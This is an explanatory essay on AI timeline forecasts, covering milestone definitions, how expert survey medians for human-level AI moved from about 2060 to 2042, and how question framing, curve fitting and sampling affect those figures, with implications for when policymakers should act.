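# What a shift in AI timelines changes for policy

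## What is an AI timeline, and what decisions rest on it?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually the level at which machines match or surpass people at nearly all work. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and many amateurs produce timelines. They may survey experts, run prediction markets, or extend past trends in computing power or in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Governments, charitable funders and the companies that build advanced AI (known in the field as labs) use timelines to decide how much to spend on safety research, what rules to write and how soon to write them.

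An AI timeline, in the proper sense, is a probability distribution over dates. Nobody knows the year, so a forecaster who takes that uncertainty seriously spreads her belief over many years, giving some more weight than others. In conversation, people often shorten a timeline to a single year, as in "he has 2035 timelines", which is handy but leaves out most of this information.

### How to read one

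Take an invented forecaster who, in October 2026, gives these chances that human-level AI will have arrived:

| By the end of | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% |
| 2034 | 30% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2055 | 75% |
| 2080 | 90% |

The year in which the running total reaches a given percentage is a **quantile** of the forecast. Her 10% quantile, or 10% year, is 2029. Her **median**, or 50% quantile, is 2040, so she thinks arrival by then is as likely as not. Her 90% year is 2080, so she sees a one in ten chance of arrival later than that or never. Her median is eleven years after her 10% year but forty years before her 90% year. Most timelines are lopsided in this way, because AI that has not yet arrived cannot arrive before today, but there is no limit on how late it can be.

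Suppose her colleague also has a median of 2040, but with a 10% year of 2036 and a 90% year of 2046. The two forecasts would look identical in a headline, but they differ greatly for a minister who wonders whether the country needs an emergency plan by 2030. The first forecaster sees at least a one-in-ten chance that the plan will be needed by then, while the second sees almost none.

Combining many people's forecasts adds a complication. The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group whose Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) began in 2016. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), each respondent supplied three pairs of year and probability. Half gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such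 as ten, twenty and fifty years ahead. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require the analyst's judgement.

The median is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%, and it may not match any respondent's own median. If one researcher puts the chance of arrival by 2045 at 90% and another puts it at 10%, their joint median is 2045, although the first researcher's own median may be 2030 and the second's 2100. For the survey's main milestone, respondents were also told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the forecasts don't account for the risk of a war that destroys the world's laboratories. Some respondents wrote "never", which the team recorded as a date 100 million years away.

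### What is supposed to arrive

Forecasters use several milestones, and the names are easier to confuse than the things.

**High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** is the main milestone in the AI Impacts surveys. The definition dates from the 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". By 2023 the question also included instructions to ignore tasks for which being human is the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

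**Full automation of labour (FAOL)** is reached when unaided machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Here too, the question was about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them to do it. Before giving a date, respondents in 2023 considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable.

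**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** broadly means AI at or above human level across most intellectual work, but writers draw the line in different places. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work. It also lists stricter definitions, one of which requires AI to equal the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The study's text was largely drafted by language models under the researchers' direction.

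**Transformative AI** is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, described it in 2016 as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Modellers often interpret this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

These milestones could arrive at very different times, as the example of a haulage firm with a bookkeeper, a dispatcher who plans the routes, and drivers shows. If AGI means AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it could replace the bookkeeper and the dispatcher while the firm still needs every driver. HLMI also requires machines that can drive through snow, chain down an awkward load and change a wheel at the roadside, each more cheaply than a person. FAOL requires machines that can do every occupation as a whole, including the driver's and the surgeon's. Transformative AI could come before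 machines can replace all the drivers, if automated office work raised growth enough across the economy. It could also come long after, because a machine able to replace every driver won't transform the economy until it is widely used.

HLMI and FAOL should arrive at nearly the same time, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. But in the 2023 survey, the median of the combined forecast was 69 years later for FAOL than for HLMI. The gap was still 56 years in the latest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Respondents may have been more cautious about FAOL because they thought through particular jobs first. The gap may also reflect the fact that only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Or they may have taken FAOL to require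 that employers had adopted the machines, despite the question's plain wording. Sarma and colleagues read it the same way, describing the FAOL estimate as one that requires economic deployment.

The same label can refer to different milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) presents a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which "HLMI" stood for "human-level machine intelligence" and required machines to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a much lower bar than requiring the same for every task, so two surveys that report different years for "HLMI" may not disagree.

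### When it exists and when people use it

The delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide use also causes confusion. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, some system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. Then firms and public bodies work it into their products and routines. Its effects on productivity, employment or the balance of power between states become measurable only after that. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no great effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

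The interval between a technology's introduction and its economic effects has no fixed length. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. That is a poor guide to software such as ChatGPT, which needed no new wiring and had 100 million users within two months. But trying a chatbot is very different from reorganising a firm around it, so ChatGPT's early growth doesn't show how quickly firms can make that change.

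In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates when AGI will arrive and how long it will then take to spread through knowledge work. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the time from then until AI actually does half of all knowledge work the "diffusion gap", and gives a 25% chance that it is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. He starts from the personal computer, which he estimates took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most jobs. He halves that figure because AI has so far spread faster than the PC did. The gap could be shorter still if AI systems can install themselves, work for which firms once had to hire IT departments. Regulation could lengthen it,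 though he notes that it has delayed even Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years.

These are one well-informed person's guesses, and he calls the ten-year figure naive, but they help show how much depends on the choice of date. Adding his two medians puts AI in half of knowledge work at about 2044, ten years after his median date for AGI. This sum is rough, since medians of uncertain quantities do not strictly add. His median for the time from AGI to AI that clearly outperforms the top human geniuses in most fields is four years. On those numbers, AI would surpass the best humans before AI of ordinary human ability had finished spreading. A ministry that waited for employment statistics to change would be responding to a technology that the laboratories had already surpassed.

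### The policy case

In debates about AI timelines, the policy case is the set of reasons for a government, funder or laboratory to spend, regulate or prepare now. A forecast is only one input to it. Sarma and colleagues observe that two officials can accept the same timeline and still disagree about what to do, because they have different goals, constraints or appetites for risk. Asking whether the date matters also combines three decisions that are better considered separately: whether to act at all, when to start, and which measures to choose.

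Whether a government should create a public office to test new AI models for dangerous abilities depends mainly on how much harm the models could do and how much of it testing would prevent. If the harm is grave and the testing works, the office is worth having whether human-level AI arrives in 2045 or 2050. The date would settle the matter only if arrival were so near that the office could never open in time, or so remote that nobody could yet say what it should test. Similarly, military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and the consequences would be enormous.

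**When** to start depends far more on the timeline. Every measure has a lead time, the years between the decision to take it and the day it works. If the testing office needs five years to find staff, secure access to the models and develop its methods, a government that wants it ready by 2040 must begin by 2035. If the target moves a year earlier, so does the latest start date. Uncertainty makes the choice harder. An office begun today would open in late 2031, and on the first forecaster's table the chance that human-level AI will already exist by then is between 10% and 30%. The government has to decide how large a chance of being late it will accept, and it cannot decide that from the median alone.

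The date also limits which measures are worth choosing. A rule requiring laboratories to report serious incidents might take a few months to bring in, while an international treaty with inspectors might take fifteen years. With five years left, the reporting rule is a better choice than the treaty, which would probably come too late. With thirty years left, there is time for both, and the rule may need rewriting several times before it matters. There is some evidence that people reason this way when they have to commit to a position. Sarma and colleagues cite 2024 wargames in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

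Much of the argument over AI policy contrasts two timelines. In the first, human-level AI arrives around 2030. AI systems already do a growing part of the work of AI research, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions tentative extrapolations in which they carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. On this timeline, only one American presidential election remains before human-level AI arrives, and a doctoral student who starts this autumn will barely have finished. In the second, progress continues but the remaining obstacles are hard, and human-level AI arrives around 2060, after eight presidential elections. Today's students would be close to retirement by then, and most of the officials who will have to deal with the result are still at school or not yet born. Each timeline also gives some probability to much earlier and later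 dates, so someone whose median is 2060 can consistently give a one in ten chance to arrival before 2035.

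## How have the medians of expert surveys moved since 2012?

In the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved between 2016 and 2022, when it was about 2060. It then fell to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 at the end of 2024. A forecast of human-level AI around 2060 now counts as a long timeline, but four years ago it was close to the middle of researchers' opinion. The oldest survey considered here, from 2012 and 2013, also produced a date in the 2040s, so the medians have not moved steadily earlier.

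### Most of a decade near 2060

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran that early survey and described it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They received 170 replies. By "high-level machine intelligence" they meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much less demanding standard than the "every task" of later surveys. The group medians ranged from 2040, for the people from the AGI conferences, to 2050, for the most-cited authors. The median of all the replies was 2040, but 72 of the 170 came from the AGI conference participants,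 who are likely to think the goal is within reach.

The first ESPAI round, in 2016, surveyed a more uniform group of researchers, all of whom had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. The combined forecast of the 352 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, 45 years away. AI Impacts had asked different people a harder question, so this result doesn't show that researchers had lost confidence since 2013.

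Two smaller surveys followed. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked about 300 experts in AI and robotics when AI would reach a milestone close to Müller and Bostrom's. The median answer was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the roboticists, and 2039 among a comparison group of non-experts. In 2018 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people attending three AI conferences. The median respondent expected AI to be capable of 90% of current human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50, so a researcher could have reported a median of 2043 or 2068 from the same survey, depending on the threshold.

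For the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part. The median for human-level machine intelligence was 2060. Zhang's team set the bar at 90% of economically relevant tasks, so this date is not directly comparable to the ESPAI figure of 2061. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team also changed many of the other questions.

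Zhang's team also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. A second survey normally reaches different people, so its median can change because of who replied, and asking the same people again rules this out. This group's combined median for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062, which was 46 years away in 2016, to 2076, which was 57 years away in 2019.

The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that researchers had become more sceptical. But it does not suggest that they were already shifting to earlier dates before ChatGPT appeared.

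### From 2060 to 2042

AI Impacts repeated its survey between June and August 2022, again asking NeurIPS and ICML authors nearly all the original questions. 738 people answered. The new median for HLMI was 2060, one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. Some accounts of this round, including Portfolio's, give 2059, the figure that AI Impacts first reported. The combined forecast was about 37 years from mid-2022, which can be rounded to either year.

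The next round took place in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched. AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 researchers took part, of whom 1,714 answered the HLMI question. Their median was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the survey little more than a year before. Over the previous six years, the median had moved by only one year. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities, and found that chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.0001).

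The year by which respondents saw a 10% chance of HLMI moved much less, from 2029 to 2027. Forecasts for narrower achievements also hardly moved. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and their 50% dates moved earlier by an average of one year. Dates for 21 of the tasks moved earlier and dates for 11 moved later. Part of the difference arises because a date only five years away cannot move thirteen years earlier. Even so, typical respondents in 2022 and 2023 made similar predictions for the next few years, and the largest changes were in the distant dates.

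The latest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024. According to Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues, and 2,052 replied. After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. Their median for HLMI was 2042, five years earlier than in the previous round.

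| Survey | Fieldwork | Milestone | Median | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, at the level of a typical person | 2040–2050 | 27–37 years |
| ESPAI | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 years |
| Walsh | 2017 | Most professions, at the level of a typical person | 2061–2065 | 44–48 years |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 90% of tasks / 99% of tasks | 2043 / 2068 | 25 / 50 years |
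| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 years |
| ESPAI | June–August 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 37 years |
| ESPAI | October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 24 years |
| ESPAI | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 | 18 years |

Only the four ESPAI rows share a definition, so only they should be compared with each other. Between the first and the last, the time remaining fell from 45 years to 18. That 27-year drop overstates the change of opinion, because eight of those years passed between the two surveys. The date itself moved nineteen years earlier, from 2061 to 2042, with eighteen years of that shift coming after the summer of 2022.

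The time remaining is still the more useful number for planning. A government that believed the median in 2016 and wanted a treaty with a lead time of fifteen years could have waited until 2046 to begin. A government that believed the median in December 2024 would have had to begin by 2027.

### The date for automating every job

Each ESPAI round also included a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns whole occupations instead of tasks. In 2023, 774 respondents answered it. The FAOL medians have moved differently from those for the question about tasks.

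| ESPAI round | HLMI median | FAOL median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 28 years later, while the HLMI date barely changed. The FAOL date then moved 48 years earlier in the 2023 survey and another 18 years earlier in the 2024 survey. The time remaining until FAOL was 120 years in 2016, 142 in 2022, 93 in 2023 and 74 in 2024. Measured in years, these shifts are far larger than those in the HLMI date. They matter less than their size suggests, because almost nobody plans differently for 2116 than for 2164, and forecasters have little to base their answers on when asked about the next century.

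Answers to other questions from the first survey also moved later after 2016. Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 answers for 18 tasks with those from later rounds and found that the dates had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 also expected truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople to be automated later than respondents in 2016 had, though they expected AI researchers to be automated earlier. So the common claim that researchers now expect these milestones sooner than they did in 2016 is true of HLMI and, from the 2023 round onwards, of FAOL, but not of most of the specific tasks and jobs, at least up to 2023. The dates for nearly all the measures did move earlier after 2022.

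The 2023 round contained a third, indirect way of estimating the date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own branch of AI had covered since they began working in it. Projecting the remaining distance at the same speed gave a median of 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 years they gave for FAOL. The projection ignores any acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress in their field had been faster in the second half of their time in it. It also concerns single branches of AI, which might each reach human level before any one machine could do everything. Still, it gives some reason to treat the HLMI series as the better summary of what researchers expect.

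### How old the 2042 figure is

Portfolio dates the publication of the 2024 round to September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. The 2042 figure is what a sample of AI researchers thought in December 2024, before any of the AI systems released in 2025 or 2026 existed, but news coverage that autumn presented it as the current view of AI researchers in general.

There is evidence that progress in the intervening months would have surprised them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Todd compared forecasts by several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments on world affairs) and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had tended to be too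 optimistic, and not by much. Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

Adjusting the old median is not a reliable way to estimate the current one. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the HLMI date moved earlier by a little over four years per calendar year. At that pace it would be near 2033 by the end of 2026, but at the pace of 2016 to 2022 it would still be 2042. The surveys don't show which is closer to the truth. People who find that AI has beaten their short-term forecasts may still leave their long-term ones unchanged if they think the hardest obstacles are yet to come. The safest reading is that the median was 2042 at the end of 2024 and has probably moved earlier since, but nobody has measured by how much.

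### The 2026 panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a more recent survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It regularly questions the same AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

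The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025, and running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This is easier to achieve than HLMI in two ways. A machine could qualify without being able to wire a house or drive a lorry, and it can cost more than the people it outperforms, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper. But the system has to be on sale and perform well above the level of a typical worker.

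The institute first asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked what year they would expect this if it did happen. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

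These dates are **conditional** on the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI has arrived. Suppose this happens in 80 of 100 equally likely futures. The conditional median is the year by which AGI has arrived in half of those 80, which is only a 40% chance overall. The overall chance reaches 50% several years later, when AGI has arrived in ten more.

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
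|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance in each row is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8, so it reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, which puts the experts' unconditional median at roughly 2057 or 2058. This estimate assumes that the chance rises in a straight line between those years. It also multiplies the medians of two separate sets of answers, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other.

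Any conditional median of this kind is earlier than the unconditional one, because the condition excludes only futures in which the event comes late or never. The gap shrinks as the probability of the event rises. If the experts had given a 95% chance, the two medians would have been less than two years apart, while at 50% or lower there would have been no unconditional median before 2100.

The ESPAI medians do not have this condition, since the team counted an answer of "never" as an extremely late date. The fair comparison is therefore between 2042 and roughly 2057, not 2050. The LEAP experts answered sixteen months after the ESPAI respondents, about a milestone that excludes physical work, yet their date was some fifteen years later. Part of the difference may be that the LEAP milestone requires the panel to agree that AGI exists, and experts can disagree about that for years after a system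 has met the definition. The two groups also differ, since the LEAP panel includes economists and policy researchers, while ESPAI surveys only people who publish AI research.

The Forecasting Research Institute's report gives no earlier AGI median from the panel, so the wave cannot show whether the experts' date has moved. It does allow a comparison on a question about AI's importance, which panellists first answered in the summer of 2025. They rated the impact AI would have by 2040 using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

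The institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both waves. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Because the same people answered both times, this is better evidence that people changed their minds than a difference between two ESPAI medians. But the change is small, and it concerns how much AI will matter by 2040, which forecasters can revise without changing when they expect AGI.

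The same wave included a short-range forecast that could be partly checked before the survey closed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, where a task's length is the time it takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year. This is an error on one benchmark and is weak evidence by itself about 2050, but it is the same kind of error as the ones Todd found.

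### Surveys since May 2026

The panel's next wave dealt with other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the chance of a catastrophe, financial losses from cybercrime, the erosion of democracy and government restrictions on releasing models.

A survey from October 2026 produced much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years, and two thirds of respondents thought AGI had already arrived or expected it by about 2031.

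The Cybernews survey does not show that the median has dropped from 2042 to around 2030. It defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. That is far less demanding than requiring every task. The sample was also tiny and included people who had contributed only to preprints. Of the respondents, 52.4% thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, which is hard to square with so many early dates. The survey does show that some working researchers now think a form of AGI already exists, a view that no ESPAI question was designed to measure.

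People inside the leading AI companies tend to expect faster progress than outsiders do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic, compared the company's staff with American adults. It found that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Neither question measures when respondents expect AGI, and employees of an AI company have better information than most people and more reason for optimism. Their answers are still relevant to the ESPAI medians because, as Portfolio reports, the ESPAI team believes its sample contains too few researchers from such companies.

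All of these surveys closed before METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026), so outsiders cannot check the figure. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had moved their own forecasts of when an AI system could replace a company's human researchers to 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

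## How much of that movement is a real change of expert belief?

The thirteen-year drop in the HLMI median in 2023 was probably mostly a real change in what AI researchers believed. It is less clear that the five-year drop in 2024 was, and none of the individual dates in the series is very reliable. The changes between surveys can be more reliable than the dates because an error that is the same in every survey cancels out when the surveys are compared. AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions each time, so flaws in the wording mostly distort the dates themselves. Changes in who responds are a bigger problem, because they can move the median even if nobody has changed their mind.

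### Tasks and occupations

The 2024 medians for HLMI and FAOL are 56 years apart, more than four times the largest shift in the HLMI median between two rounds. Different people answered the two questions, but the two groups should hold similar views on average because each respondent takes a random path through the questionnaire, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains. Later processing didn't create the gap either, since it also appears in the raw answers. According to Adamczewski, when respondents in 2023 were asked when the chance would reach 50%, the typical answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

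Grace and colleagues reason that if both questions concern the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording produced it. Portfolio reports that the team still had no clear explanation in 2024.

One possible explanation for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is that only the HLMI respondents were told to assume undisturbed science. By 2051, the 2023 curves reach 20% for FAOL and a little above 50% for HLMI. If disruption alone explained the difference, respondents would have to think a catastrophe bad enough to prevent automation was about 60% likely by then. AI researchers as a group are surely not that pessimistic, so the instruction can explain only part of the gap.

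Even if the FAOL respondents were thinking of adoption, the gap is longer than American factories took to benefit from electricity. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether respondents really expect people to have AI that does everything better and then leave it idle for generations.

The order of the questions seems a more likely cause. The FAOL respondents had just thought about particular jobs, while the HLMI respondents could answer without picturing any job. "Every task" includes a surgeon's hardest operation, but a busy researcher may read it as "AI is about as capable as people" and give a date for that. If so, the HLMI medians are dates for an easier milestone than the one in the official definition.

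On this account, many researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when surveyed, guided by the question's wording. Adamczewski found that news reports and other publications had used the HLMI figures far more often than the FAOL ones, so the public has mostly heard the HLMI result. A journalist could have written just as accurately in early 2024 that AI researchers did not expect machines to be able to do every job until 2116.

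### A year or a probability

The form of the timing question matters too. The survey team calls it the **fixed-probabilities** framing when respondents give years for set probabilities, and the **fixed-years** framing when they give probabilities for set periods. A person with a definite forecast would give consistent answers to both. Adamczewski's tables show what the typical (median) respondent wrote in 2023:

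| Fixed-probabilities framing | Years from 2023 | Fixed-years framing | Chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 | Within 40 years | 50% |

The fixed-probabilities group gives HLMI a 50% chance within twenty years, while the fixed-years group gives it a 30% chance by then and reaches 50% only after forty years. The full curves show a similar gap. Grace and colleagues report a median of 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second, or about 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

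Grace and colleagues found in 2016, 2022 and 2023 that asking for the chance of a milestone within a fixed number of years gave later dates than asking for the year when the chance reaches 50%. This may be because asking for a year encourages people to assume that it is reasonably near, while asking for the chance within ten years makes it easy to write a small number. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can shift a forecast of the same milestone by ten to fifteen years. This is as large as the whole drop of 2023, so anyone who compares surveys that worded the question differently could mistake the effect of the wording for a change in expert belief.

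This danger is small within the ESPAI series because every round uses both framings. In 2023, even the half who received the framing that produces later dates put HLMI only 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both halves together in 2022. The 2023 drop would therefore have appeared under any mix of the two framings that year.

### From three points to one curve

The smooth curve that the team fits to each respondent's three points comes from the gamma family, a set of lopsided distributions that start at the present day and trail off into the distant future. Two adjustable numbers determine its shape. A computer chooses the version that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

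error = Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

Here pᵢ is the probability the respondent gave for time tᵢ, and F(tᵢ) is the height of the fitted curve at that time.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but generally not three, so it often misses one of the respondent's answers. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases it misses the 10% or 90% answer completely. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, reducing the doubt from one in ten to about one in 5,000. This can happen because the formula gives a miss of five percentage points the same weight at 50% and at 99%, although near certainty a few points can be the difference between some doubt and almost none.

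This sounds worse than it is. When Adamczewski used flexible curves that pass through all three points, the overall forecast hardly changed.

The averaging of the curves matters much more. For n respondents and a future year t, the team calculates:

P(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The alternative is to take the median probability for each year. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 1%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 90%. The average is 20%, while the median is 2%. Neither is a mistake, but the average allows one confident person to outweigh four doubters, while the median would still be 2% if that person had said 10%. Adamczewski found this pattern in the real FAOL answers for 2040 and 2060, where a large majority gave very low chances and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers split into two camps, one near zero and one near certainty.

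His own analysis of the 2023 data uses the middle value. It also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers because he thinks they concern much the same event.

| 2023 forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, middle values | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method puts the FAOL median at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The combined forecast's median is 26 years later than the HLMI median of 2047. Yet it reaches 80% probability sooner than the HLMI curve, because taking middle values removes the influence of extreme views at both ends.

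Adamczewski's figures show how much a headline date depends on choices that few readers know about. They don't establish 2073 as the corrected answer, because he has only moderate confidence that pooling the two questions is an improvement and very low confidence that medians are better than averages. He covers only the 2023 round, so his figures don't measure movement between rounds.

He is most confident that analysts should show how far respondents disagree. In the combined data, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. A thirteen-year shift in the median is modest compared with these differences. The confidence band around the published curve narrowed in 2023, but Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects the larger sample, not growing agreement.

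### Who answers

About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 replied, down from 15% in 2023. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't, which is hard to know.

AI Impacts answers that the 2023 response rate was normal or better for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a comparable survey of AI researchers got 4%. The team pays respondents and sends many reminders so that people without strong opinions also take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", with no mention of danger. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished the survey. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, both for the whole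 sample and for respondents who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

That last result is good evidence against the charge that worried activists fill the sample, but it concerns the risk question, and people can expect rapid progress without being worried by it. A researcher excited by the latest models may be more willing than a bored one to spend fifteen minutes on "the future of AI progress", and a vague invitation does not prevent this. The evidence on dates is thinner, and some of it suggests a bias in the opposite direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others and were only 84% as likely as the average person to reply. Correcting for this alone would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

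The most obvious change in the sample between 2022 and 2023 was the move from two publication venues to six. If authors at the four new venues were more optimistic about AI, adding them could by itself have caused the drop. Grace and colleagues compared authors from the original and new venues and found that they held similar opinions, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation for the thirteen-year drop.

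AI Impacts surveys people who have published recently, so each round also reaches a somewhat different population. Students who entered the field because ChatGPT impressed them will in time replace older researchers who remember earlier disappointments. The median forecast would then fall even if no individual changed her mind. This would still be a real change in what the profession believes, but it would be weaker evidence about AI, since nobody would have revised a forecast after looking at new results. Replacement is also too slow to explain most of a thirteen-year drop in little more than a year.

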